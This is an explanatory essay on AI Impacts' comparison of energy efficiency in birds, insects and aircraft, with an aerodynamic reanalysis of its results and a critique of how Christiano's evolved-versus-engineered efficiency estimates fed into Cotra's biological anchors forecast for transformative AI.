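# Evolved and engineered flight compared: what the efficiency of birds, insects and aircraft says about forecasting AI

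## The AI Impacts study of flying animals and machines

Evolution and human engineers have worked on many of the same problems. Both have produced things that fly and things that process information, namely brains and computers running artificial intelligence (AI). Flight is easier to compare because aircraft have existed for over a century and the comparison requires only fuel figures and a few biology papers. In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI will develop and what effects it may have, took up the question of whether comparing aircraft with birds can teach us anything about how AI will compare with brains. A year later it published a study of the energy efficiency of two animals and nine flying machines, written mainly by Ronny Fernandez.

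### The plan of December 2019

AI Impacts had planned something much larger. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) listed 32 problems that engineers and evolution would both solve better if they could. Flying, hovering, swimming and jumping are on the list, and so are pumping blood, liver function, recording light, adhesiveness, toxicity and storing energy. For each problem the researchers meant to find the best evolved solution and the best engineered one, with figures for how well each performs and, on the engineering side, figures over time. They would then ask five questions:

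1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best design, and then to match it, double it or triple it?
2. What does the curve of engineers' progress look like around the point where they draw level?
3. When engineers first match evolution's performance, how much energy or mass does their solution need compared with evolution's best?
4. Once engineers have an equally good solution, how long do they need to find one that is also more efficient?
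5. How closely does the first equally good engineered design resemble the evolved one?

The inference to AI depends on the answers being similar across problems. If engineers had taken about as long to catch up with evolution in adhesives as in jumping and in recording light, that would be some reason to expect a similar delay with minds, and closer agreement would make the reason stronger. The argument needs a good number of cases, but AI Impacts published only one, flight. In its list of the year's work, AI Impacts (2020) credited the project with the flight study and the eleven pages of calculations behind it, one for each animal or machine. The project's section of the AI Impacts wiki has since added one more aircraft but no other problem, and the project's plan still carries a notice that it has no results. Other researchers have compared more technologies, with different methods.

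### Two metrics and a worked example

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scored each flyer on two metrics. Distance per energy is the distance travelled divided by the energy used, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). Mass-distance per energy multiplies that ratio by the flyer's mass and is given in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). A butterfly and an airliner that flew the same distance on the same energy would score equally on the first metric, but the airliner would score higher on the second because its total mass, including its own structure and everything it carries, is greater.

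The study mentions turning, hovering, climbing, landing and time aloft as other things one could measure, and a different choice could produce a different ranking. Flyers could glide without penalty, and the study counted only the energy in food or fuel, not energy taken from the wind, which matters a good deal for the two animals.

Fernandez (2020) calculated the score for the Boeing 747-400 airliner, for example, from its fuel use on a medium-haul flight, 10.77 kg per kilometre. Aviation fuel contains around 44 megajoules per kilogram, so the aircraft uses 10.77 × 44, or about 474 megajoules, per kilometre. Dividing 1,000 metres by 474,000 kilojoules gives a score of 0.0021 m/kJ, or roughly two millimetres of flight per kilojoule.

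The second metric also requires a mass, and Fernandez did not know how heavy the aircraft was when it burned fuel at that rate. The entry therefore uses both ends of the possible range, the operating empty weight of 183,523 kg and the maximum take-off weight of 396,893 kg:

- 183,523 kg × 0.0021 m/kJ ≈ 390 kg·m/kJ = 0.39 kg·m/J
- 396,893 kg × 0.0021 m/kJ ≈ 830 kg·m/kJ = 0.83 kg·m/J

The lower figure is for a 747 with no passengers or fuel. The plane cannot fly without fuel, so the true value must be higher.

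Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, used an average ground speed of 12 metres per second and an energy cost of 0.050 kilojoules per second. The energy cost came from a published estimate that the birds in flight use energy at 2.35 times their basal metabolic rate. Dividing speed by energy cost gives 240 m/kJ, and multiplying by the weights of the lightest and heaviest adults, 5.9 and 12.7 kg, gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J. This calculation uses the same energy cost for both weights, although a heavier bird presumably uses more energy. For both the best animal and the best machine on this metric, the whole spread between the low and high scores comes from uncertainty about weight.

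### The choice of flyers and the results

Fernandez and colleagues chose their sample informally. They started with the 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, choosing the two animals because both are famous for long journeys and have very different bodies. The three were surprisingly close together on mass-distance per energy, so the researchers looked for machines whose builders had cared more about fuel. They added the paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a motor and propeller on the back) and two record-breakers: the Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel in 1979, and the Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic in 2003 on less than a gallon of lantern fuel. They also added several more planes "for reasons that are now obscure". They wanted to include microdrones too, but found no data.

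The study covered nine machines but only two animals. If anything, this favours the machines, which had more chances to produce a high score, though the two animals were not a random sample.

The quality of the inputs varies a lot. For the model aeroplane, *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm* (Fernandez, 2020) uses a recorded distance of 3,028 km and a known quantity of fuel, and its main guess is the fuel's exact composition. The pedalled aircraft needed more guesswork because the pilot's average power was unknown. *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross* (Fernandez, 2020) uses a low value of 200 watts, which one of the AI Impacts researchers could sustain on a bicycle for three hours, and a high value of 318 watts, taken from the uploaded ride data of a Tour de France stage winner. The inputs for the monarch are the weakest. *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly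 flight* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes its numbers as "very rough estimates", and its figure for the energy used in flapping flight comes from a different species of butterfly.

The table shows the scores that AI Impacts published in December 2020 for six of the eleven flyers. A single number means the low and high estimates are the same.

| Flyer | Mass-distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
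|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.080–0.18 |

The albatross scores highest among animals on mass-distance per energy, 2 to 8 times higher than the best machine, the 747-400. The factor is 2 if the albatross's low score is compared with the 747-400's high score, and 8 if the albatross's high score is compared with the 747-400's low score. The butterfly travels 3,000 to 20,000 times farther per unit of energy than the best machine on that measure, the Spirit of Butt's Farm. The albatross also travels farther per unit of energy than any of the machines.

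The eleven flyers' scores also vary much more on distance per energy than on mass-distance per energy. Their dist
per energy spans more than eight orders of magnitude, a factor of over a hundred million. On mass-distance per energy, the middle estimates all fall within a factor of a hundred, and the albatross, which scores highest, is about fifty times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, which scores lowest.

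In its list of key questions, AI Impacts (2020) summarized the finding by saying that nature is responsible for the most energy-efficient flight. Katja Grace, who edited the flight pages for AI Impacts, wrote that evolution "mostly won". "Mostly" is the right word because, on mass-distance per energy, the middle estimates for four of the nine machines are higher than the butterfly's.

### How AI Impacts read the results

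AI Impacts called the figures weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could achieve on either metric. The sample had only eleven flyers, and neither engineers nor evolution had optimised any of them for these metrics alone. The Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person, the paramotor flight was an attempt on a record open only to paramotors, and an albatross's body has many functions besides crossing oceans. AI Impacts suggests that engineers or evolution might do far better by optimising directly for one of the two metrics.

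When AI Impacts announced the project in *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a commenter with the username gavintaylor made a similar point. The commenter noted that evolution works under constraints that engineers don't face, since organisms must assemble and reproduce themselves, and they run on organic chemistry at room temperature with whatever energy and materials they can gather. Evolution also favours survival and reproduction over any single measure of performance. Writing from experience in bio-inspired design, gavintaylor expected biology to be strongest in efficiency, because resources are scarce in most environments. If that is right, evolution should do well on energy per distance, and its lead there may be weak evidence of how it would do on speed or strength.

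A butterfly, a pedalled aircraft and a jumbo jet have almost nothing in common in design, yet their middle estimates for mass-distance per energy are within a factor of three of one another. AI Impacts took this as some evidence that the narrow range is natural for some reason, in which case a more determined effort would not easily lead to much higher scores. This is in tension with the suggestion that a flyer designed for the metric might do far better, and AI Impacts does not choose between the two. It also gives no mechanism that would keep flyers within the range, so the clustering could easily be an accident of which eleven cases were informally chosen.

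### Change over time, and the five questions

The machines span most of the history of powered flight, so they also form a rough time series. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) put the first successful aeroplane, of 1903, at 0.022 to 0.061 kg·m/J. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (2020) put the Wrights' 1910 aircraft at 0.036 to 0.12. The Vickers Vimy, a bomber from the end of the First World War, scores 0.081 to 0.25, and the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, scores 0.25 to 0.50. The 747-400, which Fernandez dated to 1987, scores 0.39 to 0.83. The middle estimate for the 747 is about fifteen times that for the Wright Flyer, a gain made over 84 years. Distance travelled per unit of energy fell by a factor of about sixty over the same period, because the weight of aircraft grew much faster than their efficiency.

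This series starts with an uncertain figure for the Wright Flyer. One of the two estimates of its fuel use rests on a 1904 Minneapolis newspaper article. The speed, 4.4 metres per second, is a ground speed from a single 852-foot flight into a stiff wind. Orville Wright's telegram home gave their average speed through the air that day as 31 miles an hour, about three times as fast. Using that speed would make the Flyer's score three times better and reduce the gain from the Flyer to the 747 to about fivefold. Starting from the 1910 aircraft instead makes the gain about eightfold. Aircraft improved on this metric in all of these calculations, but the rate of improvement is uncertain by up to a factor of three.

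The study partly answers the question about catching up with evolution, one of the five posed in 2019. The 747's middle estimate for mass-distance per energy is a little over a quarter of the albatross's, so eight decades after the first powered flight, engineers had probably not reached half the efficiency of evolution's best flyer. They had passed the butterfly within about forty years, by the time of the Mustang. These comparisons use the list as it stood in 2020. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) added a solar-powered drone at 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's score, but the calculation counts one charge of the drone's batteries and none of the sunlight.

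No machine in the 2020 results matched the albatross, so the study had no crossing point whose shape it could describe. It also did not attempt to measure how closely engineered designs resemble evolved ones, although a rigid wing with a separate propeller is plainly not how a bird flies.

The remaining questions compare efficiency with absolute performance, meaning how much a flyer can do regardless of how much energy it uses. The study measured only efficiency, but its figures allow a rough answer if we measure performance by the weight a flyer can get into the air. The Wright Flyer weighed 274 kg empty, far more than any living bird that flies, and moved its mass with about a fiftieth of the albatross's efficiency. Engineers surpassed birds in lifting weight on their first successful attempt, but by the 2020 figures they were still behind on efficiency 84 years later.

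## What the flight figures measure: size, wind and sunlight

AI Impacts had no explanation for why such different flyers score so similarly on mass-distance per energy. Basic aerodynamics explains the similarity with a formula in which only two inputs differ between flyers. The same formula shows that the albatross's score, the highest, is more than a bird could reach under its own power.

### Level flight in still air

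When an aircraft flies level at a constant speed, lift (the upward force) equals its weight, and thrust equals drag (the air's resistance). A plane with a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 therefore needs thrust equal to one eighteenth of its weight. With its engines off, it would glide 18 metres forward for every metre of height it lost.

Energy is force times distance. Carrying a mass m over a distance d therefore takes useful energy of m × g × d ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². But engines and muscles waste most of the energy in their fuel or food. Conversion efficiency is the share that becomes useful thrust, and dividing by it gives the total:

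energy = m × g × d ÷ (conversion efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio)

Rearranging this gives the study's second metric:

mass-distance per energy = m × d ÷ energy = conversion efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ g

*A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, a University of British Columbia physics page from the C21 Project, uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and an engine efficiency of 35% for the Boeing 747. The score should then be 0.35 × 18 ÷ 9.8, or about 0.64 kg·m/J. Fernandez used the 747-400's fuel use and weight to calculate a range of scores with a midpoint of 0.61.

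Mass does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, but it could still matter if large flyers had much better lift-to-drag ratios than small ones. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a copy of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, uses a simple model to explain why they mostly don't. A flyer needs thrust for two purposes, to push through the air and to throw air downwards so that it stays up:

thrust = ½cρAv² + ½(mg)² ÷ (ρv²S)

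Here c is the drag coefficient, ρ the density of the air, A the flyer's frontal area, v its speed and S roughly the square of its wingspan. Pushing through the air takes more thrust at higher speeds. Staying up takes less thrust at higher speeds, because a faster flyer meets more air each second and can push it down more gently. Total thrust is lowest when the two terms are equal, and its value is then mg × √(cA/S). Speed and air density cancel out, and so does size, because A/S is a ratio of two areas and depends only on the flyer's shape.

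The model is rough, predicting a thrust of 130 kilonewtons for a cruising 747 that needs about 200. But the lift-to-drag ratios MacKay lists are close together: 17 to 19 for three airliners, 12 for a common tern and 20 for an albatross. Body fat and jet fuel hold similar amounts of energy per kilogram, so he predicts that birds and planes that start out nearly half fuel should all fly about 13,000 km nonstop. The record flights he cites are 11,000 km for a bar-tailed godwit, which weighs about a kilogram, and 16,560 km for a 747. A specially designed plane, the GlobalFlyer, flew 41,467 km, but fuel made up 83% of its take-off weight and the jet stream helped it.

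The narrow band does not result from which eleven flyers AI Impacts chose. According to C21 Project, engine efficiency rose from about 17% to 35% in fifty years, and lift-to-drag ratios rose from about 8 for a flying boat of 1920 to 20 for an airliner of the 1980s. Combining the two low values gives 0.14 kg·m/J, and combining the two high values gives 0.71, only five times as much. The Wright Flyer's published score is well below 0.14, but correcting it for the headwind would raise its midpoint to about 0.13.

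The formula also helps show whether a flyer designed for the metric could do far better. Conversion efficiency cannot exceed 100%, so in still air nothing with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 can score above 2.0. Sailplanes have much higher ratios than airliners, but they carry almost nothing. For ordinary airliners, MacKay estimates that blending the wing and body would save 9% of the energy and that smoothing the airflow over the wing would save 7.5%.

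### Distance per energy and size

Dividing the formula by mass gives the study's other metric:

distance per energy = conversion efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ (m × g)

If two flyers are equally efficient per kilogram but one is a thousand times heavier, the heavier one will fly a thousandth as far on a kilojoule. A 747 at the middle of its weight range is about 480 million times as heavy as a monarch butterfly. On the published midpoints, the monarch flies about 170 million times as far per kilojoule. The difference in mass more than accounts for this gap of eight orders of magnitude, and the 747 is almost three times as efficient per kilogram.

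The butterfly's lead of 3,000 to 20,000 times over the best machine, the Spirit of Butt's Farm, also comes largely from its lower weight. The machine's two scores imply that it weighed about 3 to 5 kg, which is 4,500 to 8,000 times the butterfly's 0.6 grams. A model aeroplane as light as the butterfly would close most of the gap if it flew as well as the larger one. This metric is therefore very weak evidence about whether evolution or engineering is better at flight.

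### The albatross and the wind

MacKay assumes that birds convert a third of their food energy into thrust, about the same share as a jet engine converts from its fuel. With that figure and a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, an albatross in still air should score 0.68 kg·m/J. Fernandez gives a range of 1.4 to 3.0, two to more than four times as high. To reach that range in still air, the bird would have to turn 69% to 147% of its food energy into thrust, and anything above 100% is impossible.

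The same problem appears in the power figures. An 8 kg albatross moving at 12 metres per second through still air needs about 47 watts of useful thrust, which takes about 140 watts of food energy. Fernandez calculates that the bird uses 50 watts, including 21 for its resting metabolism.

Most of the missing energy comes from the wind. Wind is slower near the surface of the sea than a few metres up, and albatrosses exploit the difference by dynamic soaring. The bird climbs into the wind, losing speed, then turns at the top and descends with the wind behind it, picking up speed again. Conners, Green and colleagues (2024) say in *Dynamic soaring decouples dynamic body acceleration and energetics in albatrosses* that this can take up 96% of an albatross's flight time. They put heart-rate and motion loggers on 26 albatrosses of two smaller species and found that the birds used energy in the soaring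 turns, but considerably less than in flapping.

AI Impacts said that it had left energy from air currents out of the score, but it excluded the wind's energy from the denominator while keeping all the distance the bird covers thanks to the wind in the numerator. This raises the albatross's score, though a reader might expect leaving out the wind to make the comparison stricter.

The still-air figure is uncertain. *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021), a review of birds and drones, cites two theoretical estimates of an albatross's lift-to-drag ratio that are 40% apart. Nobody has measured an albatross in a wind tunnel. If the ratio is 12 instead of 20, the score drops to 0.41. So without wind, an albatross could be anywhere from two thirds as efficient as a 747 to about equal to it.

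Soaring can save a bird much of the energy it would use flapping. An Andean condor and a trumpeter swan both weigh about 11 kg, but the condor flaps for 0.1% of its time in the air and the swan for 99%. idw's *Wild birds rewrite rules for travel* (2026) reports that the condor uses 79% less energy per kilometre, so it goes nearly five times as far on the same food. The figure comes from a study in *Science* led by Martina Scacco, which used 17 years of tracking data from 850 birds and bats. Estación Biológica de Doñana's *Wild birds rewrite the rules of locomotion* (2026) puts the data at nearly 195,000 stretches of flight. The study estimated energy use from how much each animal flapped rather than measuring it directly, but a factor of nearly five between two evolved flyers of equal weight is larger than the gap between the albatross and the 747 at their midpoints.

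Soaring is arguably part of what evolution achieved, since an albatross needs the right wings and considerable skill to draw energy from the wind. The published score is a fair measure of how much food the bird needs to cross an ocean. But if the score leaves out the energy an albatross takes from the wind, it should also leave out the energy machines take from their surroundings. Gliders have long soared without engines, and Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports a $700,000 grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for drones that imitate the albatross's technique.

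### The monarch

In *Flights of wonder*, her 2020 post about the study, Katja Grace noted that wind energy seemed central to how monarchs fly. It is also central to their score. For the high estimate, AI Impacts assumed that a monarch soars 85% of the time and spends the rest in slow powered flight, or cruising. On average, it then travels 3.81 metres and uses 0.0064 joules each second. Soaring provides 80% of the distance but uses under a fifth of the energy, because the calculation assumes that soaring takes about as much energy as sitting still. The 85% figure comes from the best soaring day that two biologists recorded in the field.

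By cruising alone, the butterfly travels 143 metres per joule. Multiplying this by its mass gives 0.09 kg·m/J, a quarter of the high estimate of 0.36 kg·m/J.

The low estimate, 0.065, assumes 50% soaring and 50% vigorous flapping. Soaring adds little, since vigorous flapping alone would give 0.06. But wind still affects the estimate, because the calculation uses a flapping speed of 13.9 metres per second, a ground speed that observers saw on some days. The butterfly's airspeed when it flaps hard is about 11 metres per second, which would give roughly 0.05 for flapping alone.

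A monarch in still air therefore scores roughly 0.05 to 0.09, about level with the Wrights' 1910 aircraft and far below a 747. MacKay's simple model leaves out a disadvantage that small flyers have. Harvey and Inman explain that on short, slow wings the smooth layer of air next to the surface tends to break away and not reattach, which severely reduces performance. The effect begins at the size of small birds, and a butterfly is much smaller.

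### A machine with free energy

AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar drone, to its list in 2022. The drone carries 24 kg of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in total. AI Impacts divided the distance of a 56,000 km flight by the energy in this one charge to get 1,490 m/kJ, then multiplied by the drone's mass of 75 kg to get 111.7 kg·m/J.

The drone's solar panels recharged those batteries every day. The entry also wrongly gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the previous record. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) describes a flight of 64 days, and New Atlas' *Unexpected end to Zephyr 8's record-smashing 64-day endurance flight* gives the distance over all 64 days as 56,000 km.

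If the Zephyr used one full charge per night, it used 64 charges, and its score falls to 1.75 kg·m/J, which is within the albatross's range. (Over 26 nights it would be 4.3.) The score of 1.75 still overstates the drone's efficiency on battery power, because it includes the distance flown in daylight without drawing on the batteries. If the drone flew half the distance at night, its score for battery flight alone is about 0.9. Even this is not quite comparable with an airliner's score, because a jet engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat, while any similar losses in producing a battery's electricity happen elsewhere, before the battery delivers it.

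The uncorrected figure of 111.7 is still useful for testing the study's rule. If free energy doesn't count for animals, it shouldn't count for machines either, and the best machine then beats the albatross by a factor of 37 to 80. The Zephyr also flies farther per unit of energy than the albatross (1,490 m/kJ against 240), though not farther than the butterfly. The Zephyr's scores don't mean much, since another 64 days in the air would have doubled them. Counting free energy for both animals and machines lowers the albatross to about the level of the 747. The 2020 headline result, that the best animal was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, depends on a list with two soaring animals and no gliders or solar aircraft.

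### Birds and machines of similar size

A fairer test compares flyers of about the same size and excludes the effect of wind. Harvey and Inman did this for gliding, using published lift-to-drag ratios for birds and for drones under 20 kg. They considered wind tunnel tests on live birds the most reliable. In these tests, researchers tilt the tunnel to find the shallowest angle at which the bird will still glide steadily, then calculate the ratio from that angle. The best results were about 13, for a swift and a jackdaw. These are minimum values, because a bird that starts flapping at a shallower angle may be able to glide there but not want to.

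Most of the drones had ratios between 3 and 14. One built to monitor volcanoes reached 18, and a hand-launched glider reached 24. Among the larger and faster flyers, at least one drone had a higher ratio than any bird tested in similar airflow. Among the smallest and slowest, the only drone was a cheap disposable glider with a ratio of 3, and the birds did much better. Harvey and Inman had expected birds to do better overall, but concluded that there was no definitive evidence either way. Their review covers only one of the two factors in the formula and leaves out how well muscles and motors convert energy.

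Hovering has had a more direct test. Kruyt, Quicazán-Rubio and colleagues (2014), in *Hummingbird wing efficacy depends on aspect ratio and compares with helicopter rotors*, spun museum wings from 12 hummingbird species like rotor blades and measured their lift and drag. They did the same with the blades of the Black Hornet, a military helicopter about the size of a hummingbird. According to ScienceBlog's *Hummingbirds vs. helicopters*, which reprints Stanford University's announcement, the blades matched the average hummingbird. The best wings, from Anna's hummingbird, were about 27% more efficient than the blades.

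This is evolution's clearest advantage in any of these comparisons, but it is small and applies only to the wing. The researchers estimated that hummingbirds would need about half as much energy to hover if they could spin their wings instead of flapping them. By that estimate, the helicopter's rotor needs less power than even Anna's hummingbird does in real flight, leaving aside the motor and the muscles.

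Bird wings are not perfectly shaped for energy-efficient travel, either. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated a grid of about 500 wing outlines, removed the impossible ones and scored the rest on four measures of flight performance. They then placed the wings of 1,139 living bird species on the same grid. One measure, the ratio of a wing's length to its width, was a proxy for energy-efficient travel. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers came closest to the best shape on this measure but were on average only 65% similar to it. Hummingbirds were close to the best shape for hovering.

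The "65% similar" figure is based on flat outlines of fully spread wings and ignores body size, so it does not mean that an albatross wastes 35% of its energy. The best shape on this measure is an extremely thin wing. Walters and colleagues suggest that albatrosses don't have such wings because they need to turn often and to take off and land at their nests. Nightjars make a similar compromise. Hedenström (2026), in *Nightjars trade off cruising speed efficiency for hovering capabilities*, reports that their broad wingtips appear to help in slow flight, when they feed, and make them less efficient at cruising speed. These compromises support AI Impacts' caution that evolution was never optimising for distance per energy alone.

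### Speed and payload

Neither of the study's metrics accounts for speed. A 747 cruises at about 560 miles per hour, roughly twenty times the albatross's average ground speed. To fly that fast, it has to deliver about twenty times as much power for each kilogram it carries. Passengers pay for the speed, and engineers have worked hard to provide it, but a slower aircraft with the same lift-to-drag ratio and engine efficiency would score the same.

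Mass-distance per energy also doesn't distinguish payload from the aircraft's own weight, so a tonne of aluminium counts the same as a tonne of passengers. MacKay estimates that a full 747 freighter is about one third cargo, so its score for moving cargo is closer to 0.2 than to 0.64. C21 Project considers energy per passenger more informative and points out that the 747-300 weighs 0.8 tonnes per seat, while the newer Boeing 787-9, built largely of composite materials, weighs 0.7. Even if the two had identical engines and aerodynamics, the lighter aircraft would burn about an eighth less fuel per seat, but its mass-distance per energy would be the same.

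## Whether evolution's lead is a regular pattern that extends to brains and chips

By AI Impacts' figures, evolution leads engineering on flight efficiency by a factor of 2 to 8, but most of that lead disappears when the comparison treats wind and sunlight the same way for animals and machines. The inference AI Impacts had in mind also requires many cases besides flight. If engineered devices used about a hundred times as much energy as evolved ones to do the same job, across jobs such as pumping blood and detecting light, a forecaster could multiply a brain's energy use by a hundred to estimate what a comparable machine will need. That estimate would be of little use if the factor varied widely between jobs, or if computing were unlike the others.

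In undated notes, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looked for such a factor. Cotra (2020) used his result in an influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, to help estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Christiano's comparison

Christiano asked how much more energy or mass an engineered device needs than its evolved counterpart for the same performance. For manufacturing, he converted prices into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, so a $1,000 machine counts as 20,000 kWh. He compared that energy with the food energy in an organ's tissue, roughly one kilocalorie per gram. Most of a machine's price pays for things other than energy, and Christiano accepts that the conversion may overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

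The table shows his published scores, converted from orders of magnitude, beside the calculations in his notes. The V100 is a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2017 and AI developers used widely.

| Device | Measure | Christiano's score | His working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse | 170 W against 0.5 W for kidneys, or 340 times |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10–100 times worse | Well under 50 W against 2.5 W, or less than 20 times |
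| Solar panel | Efficiency | 10 times better | Slightly better than photosynthesis |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 10,000 times worse | 4,000 days against half a day for the fastest water plants |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 100 times worse | 20,000 hours against 12 for a liver, or 1,700 times |
| Photodetector | Performance for a given power | 1,000–10,000 times worse | About 1,000 times |
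| V100 | Computation per watt | 10–100 times worse | 300 times, or about 30 after corrections |
| V100 | Manufacturing energy | 10,000 times worse | About 100,000 times |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse | None |

Christiano concluded that engineered devices are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones, and that manufacturing adds a further two to four orders. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

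The consistency is hard to see in the table. Six of the rows measure how well things run, leaving aside what it takes to make them. In those rows, engineered versions range from ten times better than evolved ones to several thousand times worse. The median is a factor of about 60 in evolution's favor, somewhat below the range in his conclusion.

The individual rows are also sensitive to rough estimates. Christiano had no figure for how much energy kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of body mass. But kidneys use far more energy for their mass than average tissue does. By the usual physiological estimates, they use 7 to 10% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 to 8 watts. Using those figures cuts the dialysis gap from 340 times to under 30.

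For photodetectors, Christiano started from a 2003 camera sensor that uses ten times as much power as the eye, with a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying the three differences puts the eye ahead by a factor of 10,000. He thought this overstated the eye's advantage, because his source measured the eye's sharpness only at the centre of vision, and he settled on about 1,000.

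The locomotion row has no calculation behind it. The notes under that heading list things Christiano wanted to look at and give a few figures for arms. An industrial robot arm weighs 20 kg and lifts 5 kg, while a human arm weighs 4 kg and lifts 20 kg, so the human arm lifts twenty times as much for its weight. These figures don't measure energy use. Flight, a form of locomotion with measured energy figures, shows a gap of less than tenfold.

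### The penalty in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's method, known as biological anchors, starts from the brain. Her central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. She assumed that a transformative AI model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) defines as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second.

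According to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the evidence for the penalty was Christiano's table and a comparison of AI systems with animals that have similar computing power. For example, Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive. Alexander could not work out what "impressive" meant here, since the bee and the system do such different things.

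A factor of ten sounds modest, but it enters the forecast twice. Cotra calculates the computation needed for training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per subjective second and P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. H is the length of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to judge whether a change to the model helped. K and α come from research on how much data larger models need. A model that does more computation per second usually has more parameters too, so raising F also raises P. Cotra reckons that ten times the computation per second means about a hundred times the training.

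Christiano's table may not support a penalty of this kind at all. The energy a machine needs for a mental task is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, and Cotra's penalty concerns only the number of operations. The energy a dialysis machine wastes is evidence about hardware, but only weak evidence about how many calculations a program needs to hold a conversation. One could make the figures fit by assuming that minds follow the pattern, but whether they do is the question here. If engineered minds use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as brains, and less efficient chips account for a factor of about 30, the remaining factor is 3 to 30, with ten in the middle.

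Cotra used the comparison again for an alternative estimate, the lifetime anchor. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ operations over the 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, it spends growing up and learning. She treated the brain's computation per second as analogous to the resources needed to run an organ, and the lifetime total as analogous to the resources needed to make one. She put Christiano's manufacturing gap at three to five orders of magnitude. This was one of four reasons for raising the lifetime figure, and she settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a thousandfold increase, to 10²⁷. Her range is hard to reconcile with Christiano's summary, in which manufacturing adds two to four orders of magnitude to an existing gap of two to three. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post sharing her report, that its numerical estimates were "very much in flux".

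A more careful test of the animal comparison gave the opposite result. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, posted the results as guicost in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (2021). She compared bees and image-recognition models on a task both had attempted, learning to classify pictures from very few examples. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then had to choose one of four others. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

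Shor estimated that image models reach similar accuracy with about 1,000 times less computation than a bee's brain. Her result suggests that AI would need less computation than a brain, whereas Cotra assumed it would need more. But the models had needed far more practice tasks beforehand, and a bee's brain does much more than sort pictures. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was biased in the models' favour by a factor of about 50 and guessed that transformative AI would need 20 times less computation than a human brain. Cotra's assumption was 200 times higher than his guess.

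### Why the factor varies

Fineness of structure may explain some of the variation between Christiano's rows. Gavin Taylor, the bio-inspired designer, commented that biology's high performance tends to be in microscopic structures. The largest running-cost gaps in the table do involve fine structure, in the kidney and the eye, while the heart, which is mostly a pump, does less well. On this view, the brain should be one of evolution's strong points. But solar panels are more efficient than leaves, which also have very fine structure.

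Christiano also chose his cases informally, and he wanted a more representative sample. Comparing real organs with artificial ones introduces bias in both directions. An artificial organ that uses a hundred times as much energy as the real one may be useless to a patient, so companies have little reason to build it. The worst comparisons are therefore missing from the table, which makes evolution's lead look smaller. The artificial organs that do exist can make the lead look too large. A dialysis machine plugs into the wall, and its buyers care more about whether it works than about its electricity bill, so its wasted energy is weak evidence of what engineers could achieve if they tried.

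The answer also depends heavily on the measure used. Solar power is ten times better than photosynthesis by one of Christiano's measures and 10,000 times worse by another. A third measure is weight. Christiano estimated that panels are about 50 times heavier than rice leaves of the same area, but he assumed that a 40-pound panel covers 10 square metres. A standard panel of that weight has 60 cells, each 156 mm across, and covers about 1.5 square metres, so panels are actually several hundred times heavier.

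Christiano noticed a problem with his own manufacturing estimates. If making a leaf took only the food energy in its tissue, the leaf should recover that energy in about a minute of sunlight. The fastest-growing plants take about half a day to double, which is hundreds of times longer. Counting only the energy in finished tissue therefore seems to greatly underestimate the energy that biology needs to make things, and Christiano used the same method for livers and brains.

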